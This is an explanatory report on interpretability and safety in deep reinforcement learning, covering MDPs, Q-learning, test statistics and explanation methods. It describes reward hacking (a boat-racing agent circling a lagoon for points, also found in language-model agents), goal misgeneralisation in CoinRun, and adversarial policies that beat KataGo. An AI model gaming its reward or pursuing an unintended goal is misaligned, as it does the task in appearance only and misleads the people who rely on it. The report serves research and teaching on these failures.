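# Interpretability and Safety as Open Problems in Deep Reinforcement Learning

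## What do policy, interpretability and safety mean in deep reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Unlike a supervised learning program, which studies examples labelled with the correct answer, the agent receives only a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts its behaviour in response. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It has given strong results in Go, video games and robotics. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) still judged it too immature for high-stakes uses such as driving and medicine, where people need to inspect a learned policy before they deploy it. Their 2021 preprint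 of the same title lists the weaknesses behind that judgement: the policies are hard to understand, need a great deal of data, may fit the training environment too closely, and may therefore be unsafe and open to attack.

### The task and its vocabulary

The example from here on is a small robot that senses the distance to the obstacle in front of it. At each step it either goes forward or turns, and it must not collide.

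In the simplest version, the robot stands in a corridor, three squares from a crate. Going forward brings it one square closer. If it turns when it is one square from the crate, it goes through an opening in the side wall onto its charging dock, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. If it goes forward from that square instead, it hits the crate and the run ends with no reward. Turning anywhere else leaves the robot where it was and wastes a step.

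The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The robot's states are the distances 3, 2 and 1, plus the two ways a run can end. Its transition probabilities are all 0 or 1 for now, because nothing in the corridor happens by chance. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine these probabilities, regardless of how the robot reached that state.

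A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. It may be deterministic, written π(s) = a, or it may give each action a probability, written π(a|s). The return is the total reward over an episode, that is, over one run from start to finish, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the robot goes forward twice and then turns. Its rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If it wastes one step, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the return falls to 7.29. Discounting thus favours the quicker route even though the rewards include no bonus for speed.

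A value function gives the expected return. The state-value function V(s) is the expected return when an agent starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows the policy. The corridor robot has six action values, assuming it follows the best policy after its first move.

| Distance to the crate | Go forward | Turn |
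|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

The best policy can be read straight off the table: take the larger number in each row. At distance 1, turn; otherwise go forward.

### From tables to networks

The robot does not start with these numbers. One way to learn them is Q-learning, which corrects an entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

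Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If every entry begins at 0 and α is 0.5, the entry for turning at distance 1 rises from 0 to 5 the first time the robot docks. On the next run, going forward from distance 2 leads to a state whose best entry is now 5, so that entry moves halfway from 0 towards 0.9 × 5 and becomes 2.25. One run later the entry for distance 3 starts to rise as well, so the reward at the dock gradually raises the entries for the moves that led there.

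This works for six entries but fails when a camera replaces the distance sensor, because every possible image is then a separate state. A camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ images, about 10³⁰. The robot would never see most of them, so the table would have no useful entries for those states.

A neural network replaces the table with a formula. It takes an image as input and outputs one estimated value per action. Because the network uses the same weights for every image, a correction made at one image also shifts the estimates for many others. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented the first deep learning model to learn control policies directly from raw pixels in this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the larger 2015 version, the deep Q-network, which covered 49 Atari 2600 games. One screen image,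 210 by 160 pixels in three colours, contains 100,800 numbers. The network processed four consecutive images at a time and had no features designed for any particular game. The design and training procedure were the same for every game, but the weights were not, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

Training adjusts the network's weights, together written θ, in small steps. For each recorded move, the program squares the difference between the network's estimate Q(s, a; θ) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this squared error. The θ⁻ in the target is a frozen copy of the weights, which the program refreshes only occasionally so that the target doesn't shift with every correction. A second family of methods, policy gradients, trains a network that outputs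 action probabilities directly, and adjusts its weights so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Many current algorithms train both kinds of network together.

The form of the trained policy matters for both interpretability and safety. The six-entry table had a number for each decision, so a person could check or change one without touching the rest. No single weight in the network corresponds to the case "crate at distance 1". The weights are shared across cases, which lets the robot cope with images it has never seen but also means that a person can't look up what it will do.

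### What makes an environment complex

Real tasks have several features that the corridor lacks, and camera input was the first. Its high dimensionality alone creates too many cases to list, so nobody can test the robot on all of them.

The next is partial observability. The distance reading gave the corridor robot everything relevant, but a camera does not show what stands behind a shelf. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the state is hidden, and the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on that state. The agent then has to remember earlier observations or infer what is hidden. Suppose one corridor in five contains a glass pane, and the sensor misses glass half the time but never falsely reports it. After one clear reading, the probability of a pane is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent; after a second, independent clear reading, it is about 6 per cent. A policy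 that uses only the latest reading cannot distinguish these two situations. Designers therefore feed in several recent observations or use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

When the floor gets wet, the robot's wheels sometimes slip, so "forward" may move it two squares, and the transition probabilities are no longer 0 or 1. The robot isn't given these probabilities and has only its own experience to learn from. If a dangerous slip occurs once in a thousand runs, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred test runs will include none.

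Long horizons make it harder to learn from rewards and allow small risks to accumulate. Suppose the robot must cross a warehouse in 100 steps before it docks. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 10 is worth about 0.0003 at the start, too little to guide the early moves. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 3.7. The designer will choose the higher value, but the learning algorithm still has to work out which of the hundred moves led to a docking or a crash. A collision chance of 0.1 per cent per step comes to about 10 per cent over those 100 steps, and to 63 per cent over a thousand.

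Adding other agents, such as a second robot or a person with a trolley, makes the outcome of "forward" depend on what they do as well. If the second robot is also learning, its behaviour changes while the first robot is still adapting to it, so from the first robot's perspective the transition probabilities change over time.

Finally, the world may change after training. Someone might move the shelves, replace the lamps or buy crates of another colour. This difference between the situations met in training and those met in use is called distribution shift. A network always outputs some action, even for an image unlike any in its training, and the number attached to that action may not indicate that the image is unfamiliar.

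These features make one another worse. For example, four of them are present at once when a person steps out from behind a shelf on a wet floor, and that situation may never occur in a training run.

### Interpretability and explanation

Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" in several ways, sometimes as synonyms. This report follows Glanois and colleagues, who treat interpretability as an intrinsic property of a model and explainability as an operation performed on it afterwards.

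The corridor rule, "turn at distance 1, otherwise go forward", is an interpretable policy because a person can work out in their head what it does at all three distances. If a large network controlled the robot using camera images instead, an engineer could still produce a picture highlighting the pixels that most influenced a decision. That picture is a post-hoc explanation. It leaves the policy unchanged and may misrepresent it. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the policy actually does. An interpretable policy doesn't need a fidelity check because people can read the policy itself.

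Whether a person can understand a policy depends on its size and inputs as well as its form. The 2021 preprint by Glanois and colleagues adopts from earlier work the idea of a simulatable model, one whose working a person can carry out by hand. A small decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, is simulatable, and a network with a handful of units may be too, but a huge tree is not. The preprint also uses the idea of a decomposable model, in which every part, including each input, makes intuitive sense. A decision rule can be simulatable even if its inputs are hard to interpret. For example, a robot might use a large network to turn the camera image into a distance, then use the corridor rule to pick the action. The decision step is clear, but nobody can see why the network reported a distance of 3 when the crate was at 1. Glanois and colleagues therefore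 consider each part of a system separately: the inputs, the model of the environment and its rewards, and the decision-making. They add that what counts as intelligible depends on the audience, since an engineer, a user and a legislator want different things.

Saulières surveys more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way to classify this work. He uses "explanation" for both approaches and sorts methods first by what they explain: the whole policy, one sequence of moves, or one action. This distinction is useful because a good explanation of why the robot just turned may be no help in predicting what it will do in the next room. However, his grouping hides a difference that matters for safety. Researchers often train a small tree to imitate a network, which is called distillation, and Saulières counts such trees as interpretable policies. That is fair if the tree then controls the robot,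 but if the network stays in control and the tree only describes it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and its usefulness is limited by its fidelity to the network.

All of this is harder for an agent that makes sequential decisions than for a program that labels photographs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives three reasons: actions have long-term consequences, actions and states depend on each other, and the agent has to gather its own data by exploring. Even in the corridor, a reader can't understand the 9 for going forward at distance 2 without knowing what the robot will do at distance 1.

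### Senses of safety

"Safe" has an even wider range of meanings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls treating safety as a single concept a common mistake, and warns that papers on safe reinforcement learning solve different problems. Three meanings recur below.

In the first sense, a safe agent respects stated limits, such as "do not collide". *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that maximising expected return does not in itself account for the safety of the decisions along the way. In the corridor, suppose the agent slips on the second move and hits the crate in 1 run in 20, and a second route to the dock has no obstacles but is one step longer. The short route has an expected return of 0.95 × 8.1, or about 7.7, and the long one has 7.29. The policy with the highest expected return therefore takes the short route and crashes in 5 per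 cent of its runs.

The designer can penalise collisions, and here any penalty above 9 keeps the robot off the short route. If better tyres cut the crash rate to 1 in 100, the penalty has to exceed 81 to have the same effect. Under a penalty, the agent will still risk collisions whenever the gain is large enough. A limit is a separate requirement, and it comes in stronger and weaker forms. A constrained MDP keeps the expected cost below a set level, which may still permit an occasional crash. The strictest form in the textbook's table, state-wise invariance, requires that the agent never leave a set of safe states. Verification deals with whether a given policy can be proved to meet such a requirement.

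In the second sense, a safe agent pursues the goal its designers intended. Suppose they give the robot a reward of 10 each time it docks but forget to end the run when it does. A robot that rolls on and off the dock all day breaks no limit and gets a very high return, but it does none of its warehouse work. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the aim of its field as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints. This definition takes the reward as given, so a method can meet it without making the agent safe in the second sense.

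The third sense is security, which means the agent withstands someone who wants it to fail. A saboteur might stick a pattern on the crate that makes the network classify the corridor as empty. Ordinary testing is poor evidence of security because a pattern that would appear by chance in one of a billion images will be there every time if an adversary has found it and printed it.

Each of these senses applies at two times. Safety during learning concerns the harm an agent does while it is still finding out what works. An agent that never tries unfamiliar actions may miss the good ones, so designers commonly make it pick a random action on, say, one step in ten. With two actions available, the robot will then drive into the crate on 1 in 20 visits to the last square, even after its table is correct. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still call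 safe exploration a fundamental challenge that limits the use of such agents in the real world. Their method keeps a finite set of candidate models of how the environment behaves and enforces the safety constraints across all of them at once. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and they tested the method in simulation and on robot hardware.

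Safety in use concerns the finished policy, usually with the random trials switched off. Most developers separate learning from use by training in simulation, where a crash does no damage, but they then depend on the simulated floor being as slippery as the real one. Preventing crashes during learning can also leave the finished policy unsafe. Suppose a technician catches the robot just before each collision, sets it back at distance 2 and lets the run continue. The robot learns that going forward from the last square only loses a little time, and the table entry for that move, which should be 0, settles at 8.1. Nothing in the table then marks the move as a crash, so when the robot is in use, with no technician to catch it, it will make that move on a route where doing so saves time.

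## Why does a high score not show that an agent is safe?

To check whether the warehouse robot is safe, a developer will usually run it many times and look at the results. But rare accidents barely change the average return. In the corridor, a robot that crashes once in 1,000 runs and otherwise takes the best route averages 8.09, compared with 8.1 for one that never crashes. Counting crashes is more informative, but it takes a very large number of runs, and some failures never appear in the count.

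### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes n runs without crashing. If its true crash rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent test runs without a crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its crash rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. A hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a crash rate of 3 per cent. Getting the bound below one in a million takes about three million clean runs, or almost six years of non-stop driving at a minute per run. If one run ends in a crash, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and meeting the same standard takes about 4.7 million runs.

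A longer job requires a lower risk per step. In the earlier example, a risk of 0.1 per cent per step grew to 63 per cent over 1,000 steps. Keeping the risk over the same job to 1 per cent would require a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 per step. Both figures assume that the steps are independent, but real steps aren't, because a robot that drifts towards a shelf starts its next step closer to it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that a policy can be robust at every single step and still violate a safety requirement as errors compound over a long run. The developer should therefore measure the failure rate over whole runs, each as long as the ones the robot will make in use.

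The formula also assumes that the robot is tested under the same conditions it meets in use, which is not true under distribution shift. Suppose the floor is wet in 1 per cent of real runs, the robot crashes in half of those, and every test took place on a dry floor. The true crash rate is one in 200, but three million tests without a crash would give a bound of one in a million. That bound is correct for dry floors only, and more dry tests would lower it further.

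Independence can fail in a similar way. If a simulator reuses the same 50 floor plans, three million runs provide strong evidence about those plans but only weak evidence about any other. The robot also influences which situations it meets, because a policy that takes a different aisle will encounter different shelves, people and puddles. Marzari and colleagues cite this feedback loop as a reason tests alone cannot rule out rare failures.

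### A high score for the wrong behaviour

Crashes are easy to recognise, so a developer can count them. Failure is harder to recognise when the only measure of success is a misspecified reward, one that does not capture the behaviour the designers want. The robot that earned its return by rolling on and off the dock all day had such a reward.

In the best-known case, described in a 2016 OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward, expecting an agent that collected them to race as well. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet it scored higher than human players typically did. Researchers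 call this reward hacking and have since found it in language-model agents too.

Testers who looked only at points would not have found the problem by running more tests, because every lap of the lagoon counted as a success. More training would have made the agent better at circling. To find the problem, somebody had to watch the boat or record something other than the reward, such as whether the boat crossed the finish line.

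### The coin at the end of the level

Even a correct reward does not guarantee that the agent learns to pursue what the reward stands for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

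For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, going right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. If the agent had fallen into the first pit instead, the researchers would have called that a failure of capability generalisation. They regard pursuing the wrong goal as potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

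To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a recorded run τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule for reacting to inputs, with no goal, and η is the prior weight given to each goal or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and if p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its runs. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a run came from an agent when the policy headed for the goal's old location, and 0.07 when it wandered at random until it hit a memorised path. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers had to judge the goal from behaviour.

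The CoinRun agent's behaviour fit both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell the two apart. The agent went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached it. The system's critic, the part that estimates value, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Using these estimates to predict where the agent would stop would have given the wrong answer every time.

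Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although its training had not rewarded colour over shape. Another agent was trained to open chests with keys in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them.

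In CoinRun, a simple remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and higher shares helped further. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over only the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere in the level. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until that region was quite large.

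*CoinRun* (2023) reports a remedy that needs no new rewards. Its agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), trained on levels with the coin at the right, then continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information there. The paper reports that ACE generalised to the correct goal. However, the agent must experience the new conditions before its behaviour in them matters. A warehouse owner could let the robot explore a new building first, but that wouldn't help with a situation nobody has met yet.

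A misspecified reward gave the boat a high score for doing the wrong thing, so the score could never have revealed the fault. Goal misgeneralisation did lower the CoinRun agent's score as soon as the coin moved, but a developer would have seen the drop only if they had thought to move the coin.

### Easier games, lower scores

Most robustness tests make the task harder, so a lower score may reflect only the added difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) mostly made tasks easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They had no access to the Atari games' source code, so they changed values in the console's memory while the games ran. In Pong, they kept the opponent still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent by overwriting the opponent's position with its previous value. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of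 over 33 games.

They tested agents that they or others had trained only on the original games, and the agents did no further learning on the variations. The main comparison covered 17 games. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the changes for three kinds of agent: a deep Q-network; PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method; and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game in parallel.

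| Game | Change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing | The agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
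| StarGunner | Enemy flyers stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Each figure comes from 30 episodes, which is enough to show that a score has collapsed, but 30 runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. The StarGunner row shows that agents sometimes benefit from an easier game. Blüml and colleagues also tested people on 15 of the games. In ten of those, IMPALA lost more than half its performance, measured relative to random play, and the other deep agents did worse. IMPALA still scored above expert humans on average across the variations in the main comparison.

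The human study included about 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134), none of them selected for skill at games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, more than five weeks of continuous play. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, drastically in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze. Since the variation always came last, extra practice may account for some of the improvement. People also already know what a car or an ice floe is, but neither this knowledge nor the extra practice explains why the agents got worse.

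Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence is strongest for Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so during training its height is a good guide to the ball's height, and earlier work had found that agents use it. Kangaroo looks more like a reward problem. The player is supposed to reach her joey, but punching monkeys also earns points, and the agents prioritised the monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, the path to the joey was clear, but the PPO agent scored nothing. In Boxing, the network may have had no useful response to a colour it had never met. A fall in score alone doesn't show whether an agent has the wrong goal or has lost a skill, so the paper's scores don't support its claim that all of these cases are misaligned.

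### Opponents that search for the weak spot

Ordinary tests are poor evidence of security, as the example of the saboteur's pattern on the crate illustrated. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested the security of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network's judgement with a search through possible continuations, and the size of that search is measured in visits.

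Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and in play it could only place stones or pass. After training with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

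The program that beat KataGo won by steering games into positions with large ring-shaped groups of stones, which KataGo's network evaluates incorrectly. It was otherwise weak at Go, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapsed, often a single move before the decisive capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the approach from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

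KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A failure rate estimated from those games would have been fair for ordinary opponents, but it would not have predicted how KataGo would perform against this opponent. Although KataGo trained entirely by playing against an opponent and was very strong on average, its worst-case performance was unreliable.

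KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from the kind of position KataGo had trouble with. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved network, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) retested that defence after it had run for longer, and also tested two others. Against the December 2023 network, a newly trained adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and, according to the companion post *Beyond the Board*, 27 per cent at 65,536. Another adversary won 91 per cent at 512 visits through a mistake by KataGo that was unrelated to ring-shaped groups. The developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, another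 new adversary won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

The second defence tested by Tseng and colleagues made KataGo harder to attack but did not make it secure. They trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds, which took more computing power to train, still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits.

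The third defence tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which most strong Go programs had used. These networks evaluate the board by combining information from small patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they might learn a local rule for evaluating groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program that used a vision transformer instead. An adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against it and plays too badly to beat amateurs, won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots, but they can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

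In July 2026, KataGo's training site announced the first official release to support transformer models, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The win rates above do not apply to these networks, because the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. But their experiment with a transformer gives little reason to expect that the new design alone will remove the weakness.

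### What better training data could fix

Once somebody notices a misleading coincidence, developers can add training data that breaks it. A few randomly placed coins helped the CoinRun agent, and runs on a wet floor would probably help the robot. Training on the changed Atari games would presumably raise scores on those games too, though Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may then overfit to those particular changes. It is harder to know which coincidences matter. In CoinRun the coin always appeared with a wall and the right-hand edge, and a real warehouse may have hundreds of such pairings that nobody has listed.

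Automated search can find some of an agent's failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two methods. MADRID looks for situations in which a trained agent plays badly, without first training an adversary. MAESTRO selects environments and opponents together so that an agent trains on difficult combinations. Such methods can turn up cases that the designers did not think of, but only among the environments their software can generate. For example, they cannot test an agent on a wet floor if the simulator does not include water.

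It is not yet known whether training data could make a Go program secure. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make the program secure. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them in their arms race. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary needed more computation to reach a given win rate after KataGo's extra training, so more such training might eventually make attacks impractical. Tseng and colleagues also propose changes other than adding data, such as training methods that look for an opponent's best reply, or a defender that keeps learning while under attack.

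More training data does not fix a wrong reward. If the boat-racing agent had trained on a thousand different courses with the same scoring, it would have learned to look for a lagoon on each one. The designers would have to notice that the reward was wrong and then change it.

Better data does not shorten the tests either. It may make the robot safer, but tightening the standard from one crash in a million runs to one in ten million increases the number of crash-free runs required from three million to thirty million. Each round of retraining also produces a new policy, which may meet different situations, so the count restarts from zero.

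## Why are policies opaque, and what do explanations made after training show?

Testing can reveal that an agent fails, but not why. To find out why, a developer might examine how the policy chooses its actions. If the policy is a neural network, the developer can read every number in it and still not know why, for example, a robot turned.

### Where the opacity comes from

Even a tiny network uses thousands of numbers to make each decision. Suppose the robot's camera has 100 pixels, and its network has a middle layer of 50 units and one output each for "forward" and "turn". That network has 5,152 weights, including biases. It uses a large share of them for every decision, so a list of the weights behind one decision to turn would explain very little.

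The middle units also have no names. One might respond to a dark patch at the lower left combined with a bright ceiling, because that combination happened to be useful in training. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that an agent's concepts may be quite different from those people use to describe its environment. A person who searches the network for "the crate" may be looking for something it does not represent. Researchers can test for a named concept with a probe, but they have to choose the concept first.

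A third difficulty is that the reasons for an action lie in the future. The robot goes forward at distance 3 because of a dock that may not be in the picture, and the value of 8.1 for that move contains no record of what produced it. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, add that agents discard the qualitative features of their training. The robot may have crashed 200 times while learning, but only adjusted weights remain. Alabdulkarim and colleagues therefore train extra models alongside the agent to estimate how each type of reward influences it.

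Memory also makes a policy harder to explain, because an action can depend on earlier observations. In the corridor that might contain a glass pane, a robot with a recurrent network may receive the same image after one clear reading as after five, and act differently. An explanation based only on the current image cannot account for the difference. Memory makes experiments harder too. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method of changing a scene and observing the effect would not work well for repeated changes to a recurrent agent, because the agent can memorise.

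### One action and the whole strategy

Suppose an engineer asks why the robot turned at distance 1, and an accurate explanation points to the crate. That explanation doesn't show whether the robot turns for any obstacle one square away, only for crates, or whenever a brown patch fills the lower half of the image. All three policies behave identically in the corridor, but the last two might drive into a person. Similarly, an explanation of one jump by the CoinRun agent would point to the pit below, whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the right-hand edge.

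Explaining an agent's final goal leaves a different gap, because the goal does not determine how the agent will reach it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the next action and the final goal as two extremes in an episode that may last hundreds or thousands of actions. Sub-goals lie between them, but the paper reports no known objective method for determining which sub-goal an agent is actually pursuing.

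Researchers have paid little attention to this middle ground, explaining sequences of actions. Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence. Some of the survey's 238 papers directly on explainable reinforcement learning are counted more than once. Half of the 176 build readable policies or readable copies of policies. He suspects that the imbalance comes from research on classifiers, where there is only a single decision or the whole model to explain. Among the 13 is a method by Guo and colleagues that predicts the final reward of a recorded episode and marks the time steps that matter most. In a lost game of Pong, it picks out the moments important to the defeat.

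### What the methods take in and put out

The main methods answer different questions, and some need far more preparation than others.

| Method | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map by perturbation | The network and one image | A heat map of the patches whose removal changes the output most |
| Saliency map by gradient | The network with its weights, and one image | A heat map of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive |
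| Shapley values | The policy, one state, and stand-in values for missing features | A positive or negative contribution for each feature |
| Counterfactual state | The policy, one state and a different action | A similar state in which the policy would take that action |
| Reward decomposition | A reward split into named parts | An expected return for each part and each action |
| Critical-state detection | Recorded states, often with their action values | The states where the choice of action matters most |
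| Policy summary | Recorded runs and a measure of importance | A small set of clips or states |

To make a saliency map by perturbation, a program hides one patch of the image, by blurring it or painting over it, and measures how the network's outputs change. Suppose the robot is one square from the crate and its network gives the correct values, 0 for going forward and 10 for turning. The program paints over the crate so that the corridor looks empty, and the values become 8.1 and 7.29, the same as at distance 3. One simple saliency score adds the squared changes:

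(0 − 8.1)² + (10 − 7.29)² ≈ 73

Painting over a ceiling lamp changes the values only to 0.1 and 9.8, which gives a score of 0.05. After the program repeats this for every patch, the crate appears bright on the map and the lamp appears dark.

Here the crate is the reason for the turn, since the network rates going forward above turning when the crate is painted over. The score alone does not show this. It would also have been 73 if painting over the crate had changed the values to −8.1 and 12.71, even though turning's lead over going forward would then have grown.

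The gradient method calculates how quickly an output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the value of turning by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is 3. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradients for all pixels, whereas perturbation requires a separate run for each patch. However, a gradient describes only very small changes. Once the network's response to the crate has levelled off, dimming one of the crate's pixels may leave the output unchanged, although removing the whole crate would change the action. Other methods build the map from attention, a part of the network that gives some regions of the image more weight than others. Of the 32 works on saliency maps that Saulières lists, 15 use attention, 10 perturbation and 7 gradients.

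Shapley values also work when the inputs are sensor readings instead of images. In game theory, they divide a team's winnings according to how much each player adds, on average, to every possible team. Suppose the robot has a distance sensor and a sensor for wet floors. The network's estimated value for turning is 8 when both readings are replaced by typical ones, 9 when only the distance is real, 8.4 when only the wetness is real, and 10 when both are real. Distance therefore adds 1 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second, an average of 1.3. Wetness adds 0.4 or 1, an average of 0.7. The two averages add up to the full rise from 8 to 10. Twenty features would have more than a million combinations, so a common method called SHAP approximates the calculation. Researchers have applied it to agents that control traffic lights and to agents that handle emergencies in power systems.

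A counterfactual state shows what would have to be different for the agent to act differently. For the robot, it might be the same corridor with the crate one square further away, where the robot would go forward. When the input is an image, a second network usually generates the altered scene, which can be an impossible one. In a Ms. Pac-Man example that Saulières reproduces, an early method was supposed to show when the agent would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man was missing from the resulting image. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) produced a more convincing scene, with her at least partly visible in a safe part of the maze. *RACCER* (2023) searches for counterfactual states that the agent could reach.

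Reward decomposition splits the expected return by source. For example, the robot can take the short route to the dock, where it crashes in 1 run in 20, or the longer route, which has no obstacles. In this example, the designer has set a penalty of 5 for a crash.

| | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | 7.695 | 7.29 | +0.405 |
| Collision | −0.225 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Total | 7.47 | 7.29 | +0.18 |

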